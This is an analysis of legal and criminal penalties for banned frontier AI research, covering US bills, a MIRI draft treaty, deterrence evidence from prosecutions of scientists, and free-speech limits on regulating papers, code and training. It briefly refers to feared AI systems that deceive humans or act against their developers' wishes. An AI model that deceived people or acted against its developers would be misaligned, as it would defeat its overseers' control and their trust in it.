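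Accounts of the penalty for companies differ. MeriTalk describes the "corporate death penalty" as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide mentions only the loss of authorisation and the forfeiture of connected assets, including intellectual property. Under this narrower penalty, Alphabet might lose Google DeepMind's models but keep its search engine, while OpenAI would have little left under either version.

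States charter most American companies, so a federal agency normally has no charter to cancel. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore require advanced AI companies to obtain a federal charter. Similarly, federal regulators have been able since 1992 to revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering, which bankers also call the death penalty. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, it paid about $3 billion and accepted a cap on its American assets, but kept its charter.

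Prosecutors have reason to be careful about charging large companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could argue for leniency on the grounds that a conviction would harm people who had no part in the crime. A company might also keep its banned research in a subsidiary so that only the subsidiary was at risk.

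Forfeiture would also give the government possession of the forbidden model. The sponsors' summary requires the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but does not specify what should happen to a seized model with only a precursor trait. A future administration might prefer to use such a model rather than destroy it.

### The comparison with weapons law

Sanders and Casar call their 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The nuclear weapons statutes carry harsher sentences and require prosecutors to prove more.

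| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowing | Any term, up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification | Knowing | Up to 10 years |
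| Making or possessing smallpox virus without government authority | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Developing or possessing a chemical weapon | Knowing | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Violating the Sanders–Casar bill | Reckless | Up to 20 years |

The bill's maximum sentence is therefore lower than the minimum for developing an atomic weapon. The sponsors may have been thinking of the offence of helping terrorists, which does carry 20 years. But every weapons offence in the table requires at least knowledge, so the bill would imprison people in circumstances where weapons law would not.

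The chemical and biological weapons statutes also depend heavily on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous toxin if the type and quantity suit peaceful research. A similar exemption for AI research would defeat the ban. AI companies would say that all their work is peaceful, and most would be telling the truth, but the ban's supporters mainly fear what a system might do against its developer's wishes.

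Congress's ban on smallpox is a better model because it covers the virus itself, whatever the owner's purpose, with an exception for work that the health secretary authorises. It also sets a measurable threshold by covering any derivative that shares more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations without a permit would have the same structure. This structure would not suit a ban on systems with a tendency to deceive, because laboratories have no test for a model's traits that is as reliable as sequencing a virus.

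In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors also lost when they used a broad weapons law against minor conduct. The Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, although the statute's wording seemed to cover her. Someone prosecuted for possessing an old chatbot might hope for a similarly narrow reading of an AI ban.

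### What the MIRI draft leaves to each country

Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each member's domestic agency to penalise restricted research, and requires each member to pass whatever laws the agency needs. The penalties must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and heavy enough to deter, but the draft does not specify criminal sentences.

A country could meet this duty with fines alone if it could show that they worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, expressly requires its members to pass criminal legislation. Letting countries choose their own penalties might help those with different legal traditions to join, but a researcher could then face decades in prison in one member state and a modest fine in another.

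*Article IX* also requires each country to set up a secure channel through which people can report restricted discoveries they made inadvertently, and to pass the reports to the treaty's Research Controls division. However, the article does not promise immunity, and few lawyers would advise a client to report without it. Congress could protect anyone who stopped work and reported within a fixed period, perhaps the 24 hours that the 2026 policy on dangerous virus research allows.

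A note suggests that members explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court's statute currently requires such crimes to be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which training a model is not. The United States and China do not belong to the court, so the extension would be symbolic unless they changed their own laws.

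### Licences, fines, court orders and signed statements

A regulator can act on much less evidence than a prosecutor, who has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. If a company exceeds the terms of its licence, the regulator can suspend the licence while it investigates. Suspension works well against companies that want to stay in business, but it can't be used against someone who never applied for a licence.

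Civil fines can also punish unintended violations. Hawley's bill would let the government sue an organisation for a fine of up to $100 million, plus three times both the damage to the United States and the cost of the lawsuit. The government could also deport non-citizens who commit the offence, even permanent residents, because the bill would add it to the list of aggravated felonies.

A $100 million fine is small for a large developer. OpenAI reportedly has sales of almost $70 billion a year, and at that rate it takes in $100 million in about half a day. The European Union's AI Act avoids this weakness by tying fines to worldwide turnover, with a maximum of 7% for the most serious violations. For OpenAI, that would be almost $5 billion.

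An injunction, a court order to stop, is the most useful tool against a run in progress. Hawley's bill lets the government seek one against a threatened violation, so it doesn't have to wait for the research to begin. In an emergency, a judge can act within days. If a company disobeys the order, the judge can fine it daily or jail an executive until it complies. But the government has to know about the run before it can ask for an order.

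Congress could also make executives sign a statement each year that their company did no banned research. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a similar duty for financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful. Under a similar AI law, chief executives would have to ask their staff what was running on the company's chips, and could no longer claim that they had no duty to check.

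Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

### Whether to imprison only those who knew

The main argument for limiting prison to knowing violations is that AI research has unpredictable results. A careful team may unexpectedly discover a dangerous capability, and the state needs that team to report it. If a prosecutor could later call the experiment reckless, the team might delete the results instead. Safety researchers would be especially vulnerable to prosecution because they look for dangerous capabilities and write down what they find.

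Supporters of the wider rule can reply that they want to prevent recklessness, since hardly anyone intends to build a machine that kills people. A chief executive who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and continues anyway doesn't know that it will happen, so an offence limited to knowingly causing danger might not cover the decision. Courts already imprison people for some deaths they caused unintentionally, although they generally don't punish the risk-taking unless someone dies.

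Supporters of criminal penalties can also argue that rich companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and companies often cover their executives' legal costs, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. This argument is strongest for salaried managers, who have comfortable lives to lose. It is weaker for a founder who expects superintelligence to bring extraordinary power or to save the world. Such a founder might accept the risk of prison as readily as the risk of bankruptcy.

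Congress could address much of both arguments by reserving long sentences for those who knowingly start a large training run without a permit, lie to the regulator or continue after a written order to stop. It could punish reckless mistakes by licensed companies with fines and the loss of the licence.

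## What prosecutions of scientists show about deterrence

Long prison terms discourage a crime only if people think the state is likely to catch and convict them. No country appears to have imprisoned anyone for making an AI system too capable. The evidence on how researchers would react therefore comes from prosecutions of scientists in other fields and of an engineer who stole AI designs from Google.

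### Gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally. The court found that they had forged ethics documents and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers. In December 2019 it sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000.

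China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited embryo has faced up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and opened a laboratory in Beijing. In 2023 he proposed experiments on editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, this time without implanting them.

Nobody has publicly claimed to have repeated the original experiment. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced in 2019 that he planned to implant edited embryos, but he held back after Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. Fear of prison may explain some of this restraint. However, scientists almost everywhere condemned the Chinese experiment, and editing an embryo can still harm the child, so the prison sentence may have added little deterrence. The case is also weak evidence of how well authorities can detect banned research, because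 the culprit publicised his own crime.

### Two American professors

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force contract to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control military drones. American law treats sharing technical data from such a project with a foreigner as an export, even if both people work in the same laboratory. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project, and in 2006 he took files about it to China although a university official had warned him not to. A jury convicted him in 2008 on 18 counts, most of them under the Arms Export Control Act, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

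An appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled items. The warnings he had ignored made his knowledge fairly easy to prove. If an AI regulator wrote to researchers about the rules, its letters would be the same kind of evidence against anyone who continued banned research.

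Thomas Butler's case had a worse effect on honest scientists. In January 2003 Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and he signed a statement saying he had destroyed the vials by accident, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and convicted him on only three of the 15 counts that concerned plague, all three for a package of samples he had sent to Tanzania. It also convicted him on 44 counts over payments from drug companies, which prosecutors had found while investigating the vials.

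Butler received two years in prison and lost his career. Several Nobel laureates protested. Other researchers could reasonably conclude from his case that reporting a problem was dangerous, and an AI developer who accidentally discovers a forbidden capability would have the same reason to keep quiet.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to copy and improve the system. Mint's *500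 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he allegedly had an intern use his Google badge to make him seem to be in the office while he was in China.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

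The remaining counts each carried up to 10 years, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Prosecutors asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and Business Today report a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

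The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, including MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that allegedly provided Zhisuan's first funding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing and says it received no warning. The government can impose such sanctions without convincing a jury, which makes them quicker than prosecution but more likely to punish the wrong firm.

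Sentences for stealing trade secrets vary widely. A former Broadcom engineer who used the company's secrets at a Chinese start-up got eight months (Justice Department, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Another engineer got 46 months for taking technology that detects missile launches (Justice Department, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). Someone deciding whether to break an AI ban would learn more from sentences like these than from a statutory maximum of 20 years.

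Ding's punishment also went beyond prison. His lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. They argued that the publicity would deter others without a prison sentence. Chhabria disagreed, saying that deterrence made a sentence without custody "hard to swallow".

Ding was an unusually careless offender. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who studies Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves had behaved similarly but less blatantly than Ding, who had advertised the technology while looking for investors. Even so, according to the indictment, Google did not discover the copying until December 2023, about 19 months after it began. As the victim, Google also had good reason to hand over its records. A company that ordered its own engineers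 to do banned research would be a suspect and might hide the evidence.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether prosecution deters scientists. The department created it to counter economic espionage but increasingly used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or funding. By the end of 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but many of the others were awaiting trial or were in China, where American police could not arrest them, so the low conviction rate does not show that most were innocent.

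The prosecutions of academics often failed. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after department officials said the application had not required him to disclose them. Chen returned to his laboratory but said he was not sure he would ever feel safe applying for federal money again.

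Congress restricts NASA from funding work with China, and prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at Roth's old university, of defrauding the agency by hiding a part-time post in Beijing. The jury at his first trial, in June 2021, could not agree, and an FBI agent admitted using false information during the investigation. The judge acquitted Hu that September, ruling that he had concealed nothing that mattered to NASA, which had received the research it paid for, and that prosecutors had not shown he intended to cheat it. The university, which had fired Hu, gave him his job back.

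Some prosecutions succeeded. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A jury also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement, and in 2025 he took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen, China.

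The threat of prosecution also changed some people's behaviour without a trial. In 2020 the FBI interviewed Chinese researchers whom it suspected of hiding military links, and arrested a few. A senior Justice Department official said that more than 1,000 such researchers then left the country. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped the charges against five of those arrested. If the official's figure is right, the arrests led many suspects to leave even though these cases collapsed. It is unclear how many of those who left had done anything wrong.

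The Wire China recounts that the Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The department found no evidence in its review that prosecutors had acted out of racial bias, but it accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created that impression.

### The effect on lawful research

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had experience with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The team also found from publication records that more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the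 year before.

The pandemic, attacks on Asian Americans and generous offers from Chinese universities probably also contributed to these moves. Frightened scientists may also have been more willing to answer the survey. For a better comparison, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2022) studied NIH's investigations into foreign ties, which overlapped with the China Initiative. They compared American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before 2018 with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. The work of scientists with Chinese partners received fewer citations after the investigations began.

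AI research would be vulnerable to the same effect. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than from the United States. A ban might lead some researchers from China to abandon permitted work on medical AI or AI safety because it resembled forbidden work, and others to continue the forbidden work in China.

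Supporters of a ban could reply that it is meant to scare people away from frontier research, and that losing some harmless projects is acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe. That argument doesn't cover researchers who move to a country without a ban, because their leaving doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. The China Initiative also pursued researchers for failing to disclose information on forms that universities and agencies interpreted differently. A ban on training runs above a published number of operations should lead to fewer mistakes of this kind, while a list of forbidden research fields could easily lead to more.

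### Why the chance of punishment matters so much

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research on deterrence in 2013. He found much better evidence that the chance of being caught deters people than that longer sentences do, especially when sentences are already long. In Buenos Aires, for example, the government put guards outside Jewish institutions after a bombing in 1994, and car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75%. A study of young offenders in Florida found only a small drop in crime when they turned 18 and began to face much heavier adult penalties.

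Most of this evidence concerns theft, violence and drugs. Researchers and executives are older and better informed than the typical car thief, and may pay more attention to the length of a sentence. They also have more to lose from a conviction, whatever the sentence. A 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found little evidence that legal penalties alone worked well, but combinations of measures such as inspections, penalties and education did reduce offending.

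Economists describe the decision with a simple model. Suppose that a crime brings a gain *G*, that the chance of punishment is *p*, and that the punishment would cost the offender a loss *L*. A person who cares only about these amounts will break the law if

*G* > *p* × *L*

A 1% chance of 20 years in prison gives an expected loss of about ten weeks, and a 30% chance of two years gives about seven months. The shorter, likelier sentence therefore deters three times as strongly, and it costs the state much less for each person imprisoned. The 20-year sentence would match it only if the chance of receiving it rose to 3%.

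The difference grows if conviction also ends a researcher's career. If the researcher considers that loss as bad as five years in prison, the expected loss is 0.25 years with the long sentence (a 1% chance of losing the equivalent of 25 years) and 2.1 years with the short one (a 30% chance of losing the equivalent of seven), more than eight times as much. The long sentence is an even weaker deterrent for people who care less about the distant future, because most of its years are far away.

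A 30% chance of punishment would be hard to achieve, because the state has to succeed at several steps. If investigators found 40% of illegal projects, prosecutors charged half of those responsible and juries convicted three-quarters of the defendants, only 15% of offenders would go to prison. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment that researchers believe they face, so a government would need to publicise its convictions.

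Mistaken prosecutions weaken deterrence too. If people who break the law have a 30% chance of punishment and people who obey it have a 10% chance, obeying reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points. Some researchers would accept the added risk and break the law, while others would leave the field or the country. A government that wanted to stop frontier research without losing lawful AI research would need to avoid prosecuting innocent researchers as well as punish those who broke the law.

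The gain from offending can also be very large. Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025. If the chance of punishment were 30%, a researcher would have to consider the punishment worse than losing $333 million for it to outweigh such an offer, and few people would consider two years in prison that bad. Under a ban, however, no legitimate company could make the offer openly, and a secret project would find it hard to pay that much without attracting attention. Funding restrictions therefore make criminal penalties a stronger deterrent by reducing what an offender can hope to gain.

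### How much research would continue

Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI draft, estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that making frontier AI research illegal under an international agreement would cut total effort on it to roughly 1–10% of the earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, does not base it on a calculation, and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

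Scher argues mainly that people and companies usually obey the law, partly because they fear punishment, and that investors would withdraw their money. This description fits large AI companies well. They have premises, shareholders and lawful products to protect, as did the listed poker company that left the American market as soon as Congress acted against online gambling. They also employ many of the people skilled enough to advance frontier AI. If the companies stopped, most of those people would lose their salaries, their colleagues and their access to AI chips.

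Past restrictions suggest that a fall of 90% or more in AI research would be unusual. Bush's limits on stem-cell funding seem to have cut American stem-cell research by well under half, though private research stayed legal. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated that Americans' alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to between 60% and 70% within several years. AI research might fall further, because a frontier model is much harder to make in secret than alcohol. But like Prohibition, a ban on AI research could weaken as people learn to evade it.

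Even a successful ban could leave a dangerous amount of research. If 20,000 people now work on frontier AI research and 1–10% of their effort continued, that would equal the full-time work of 200 to 2,000 people. Scattered lawbreakers would accomplish much less than a company of the same size, since they could not openly recruit, publish or share chips. A single secret laboratory with 200 of the best researchers would be a much greater threat than scattered lawbreakers.

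The estimate is more convincing for established companies than for small experiments. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. A researcher who owns one might put the chance of punishment near zero, in which case the severity of the sentence would hardly matter. The estimate also assumes an international agreement. If only the United States banned the research, some of it would move abroad.

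### Commitment, prestige and state backing

Some researchers would continue because they think the law is wrong. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, founded the website Sci-Hub in 2011 to give away academic papers that publishers charge for. American courts ordered her to pay two publishers almost $20 million in total, but she lived beyond their reach and kept the site running. Someone who believes that superintelligence will cure most diseases could feel at least as strongly about AI research as Elbakyan does about free access to papers. Scher expects ideologically motivated researchers with few resources to make slow progress, unless they discover a new approach.

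Other researchers would break the ban because they want to be first. The court that convicted He Jiankui said he had pursued fame and profit, and he had hired an American publicist before announcing the births of the gene-edited babies. Offenders who want recognition are easier to catch because they publicize their work, but if that work is a dangerous AI system, an arrest after the announcement might be too late. A government could weaken this motive by persuading journals and prize committees to refuse illegal work, though that would matter more to academics than to someone hoping to become rich.

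State backing can make prosecution ineffective. A government that wants the research can protect the people who do it, pay them well and treat them as patriots. Those researchers face almost no chance of punishment at home, and a foreign arrest warrant only limits where they can travel. Scher lists covert state projects among the three main threats to a research ban.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working for a contractor in the Netherlands in the 1970s, then used them in Pakistan's enrichment programme, which he ran. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. Khan became a national hero, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology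 to other countries, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

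## Free speech, academic freedom and other legal limits

A government that wants to prosecute researchers must also stay within its own constitution. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but how far it would protect AI researchers depends on what they do. Suppose the university group with eight chips finds a way to train language models with less compute. Its members discuss the idea, publish a paper and post the code, and a company then uses the code in a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Legal protection is strongest for the discussion and weakest for the training run. Most of the court cases concern papers and code.

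### Discussing the idea

Congress cannot punish people for their thoughts, and it has little power to restrict general discussion. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may even call for lawbreaking unless they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A researcher could therefore tell a conference that everyone should defy the ban and build superintelligence.

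The First Amendment does not protect talk that is part of a crime. If two engineers agree to start an illegal training run, prosecutors can use their conversation to prove a conspiracy.

Congress can also forbid some kinds of advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The United States had listed both as terrorist groups, and federal law forbade giving them training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three, partly because peaceful help could free up resources for violence. Americans could still speak in the groups' favour if they did so independently.

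By analogy, Congress could probably forbid Americans to advise a foreign laboratory that it had listed as a threat, while leaving them free to publish the same advice. The decision would give less support for prosecuting someone who advises an American company, because the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same rule to domestic organisations.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that shares an author with the MIRI draft, argues that courts may accept future, uncertain harms as a reason to restrict speech about AI. It relies on *Holder*, in which the government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. However, both groups had already killed many people, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

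### Publishing a paper

To keep a method secret, a government has to block any paper describing it before publication. Lawyers call an order that does this a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

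The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons until the government declassifies it. The restriction covers even a private person's own discoveries from the moment they exist, so lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government does not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. People who disclose it can go to prison for up to 10 years if they have reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help another country.

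The government has tested this rule against a publisher only once. In March 1979 it asked the federal court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm free speech, but that wrongly letting it publish could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also stressed that a specific statute covered Morland's information, whereas none had covered the Pentagon Papers.

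The magazine asked the Western District of Wisconsin to reconsider, arguing that the three key concepts in the article were already public, but Warren refused. After other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No appeals court ruled on the order, so other judges are free to ignore Warren's decision.

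Congress could write a similar rule for AI research, and Warren's reasoning would help defend it. Like Morland's article, a new training method is of little use without industrial equipment but could save a developer years. The government would find it harder to prove the danger, however. Everyone in Warren's courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb does, but AI experts would disagree about whether a paper on efficient training brings a catastrophe closer. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent supports a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The government could now cite the July 2026 incident at OpenAI as evidence, but it would still have to connect a particular paper with a particular disaster.

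Prosecutors could avoid the rule against prior restraints by charging the researcher after the paper appeared. They would still need a very strong justification for punishing someone over the content of a publication. A trial might also spread the secret further, because the prosecution would have to show why the method was dangerous. Mark and Scher note that, for this reason, officials often discipline leakers of classified information administratively.

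A treaty would not remove these limits. A government could hold its own laboratories to the MIRI draft's rule against teaching or publishing banned research. But the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concluded that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the United States could not rely on the treaty to silence a private researcher.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, also gives American academics some protection. It generally leaves unclassified fundamental research unrestricted. Gupta and Reddie object that Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI would overturn this policy. Under the bill, researchers who posted their code publicly would count as exporting it if a Chinese organisation downloaded it. But the directive is only presidential policy, so Congress can override it and any president can withdraw it.

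### Posting the code

Export rules have covered published code before. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software, and officials treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. A district judge ruled for him in 1996. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the government's appeal by two votes to one, holding that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression.

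The Ninth Circuit's decision in Bernstein's case, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, lasted less than five months. In an order of 30 September, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules the following January, and the larger panel never ruled. According to Camp's *Code as Speech*, a similar suit by the engineer Philip Karn went back to a lower court because the rules had changed.

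The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed book chapter that contained such code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harm is real. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

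A program's function mattered more in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because Congress was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. Courts have often upheld software restrictions on similar grounds since then, according to Mark and Scher. In one case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the prosecution continue.

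The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) went further in the government's favour. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, lost because its complaint did not explain what they expressed, and it had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details.

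An AI company could avoid that mistake. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, if judges find it expressive enough. The decision binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Supreme Court has never decided that question.

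The First Amendment would probably cover a short program that demonstrates a new training method, because it resembles Junger's code. Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that it learns in training, because weights instruct a machine and engineers do not discuss them one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion left open whether object code is protected, although they read it as denying protection. Their conclusion still seems likely under the Third Circuit's test, unless a developer could show that researchers use the weights to exchange ideas about how the model works.

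### Running the training job

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, responded in 2023 to an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings, he argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium, that Congress's power to do so had limits, and that companies might have a First Amendment right to train models.

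His free-speech argument starts from the right to receive information, including from the internet. He argues that a company that gathered its data without breaking copyright law or a contract may also have a right to train a model on it. He calls this argument good but untested. A company could add that a language model is a tool for producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large purchases of ink and paper because it singled out the press. A ban on training might similarly burden everyone who wants to write with a better model.

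Congress would have a reasonable answer to both points if its law used a compute threshold. The limit of 10²⁵ operations applies regardless of what the data contains or what the model will output, and it leaves people free to use smaller models. Even if a court treated training as expression, it would probably ask only whether the limit served an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law under that standard in 2025, although the app had about 170 million American users. The Court gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

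Parts of the Sanders–Casar bill would be harder to defend. A court might treat its rule on systems that can deceive humans as a restriction on content. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drafted law. The pause also has no fixed end, because it depends on when the new department is ready. If training counts as speech, a licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. A company that cannot apply for a licence has none of these.

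Villasenor's doubts about Congress's power are weaker. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power let Congress ban growing marijuana at home for personal medical use, because of the effect on the national market. A training run on thousands of chips bought from another state is much more clearly commercial. He was right that companies would sue at once, and a judge could suspend the ban while the case continued.

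### Acting without a new statute

His objection about authority remains strong if a president tries to impose a ban alone. Only Congress can create a federal crime, so an executive order could make training a model a crime only if an existing statute already punished disobeying such an order.

Under the major questions doctrine, existing regulators need clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court would very probably treat a halt to frontier AI as such a matter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected a plan that would have pushed power companies from coal towards cleaner sources, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

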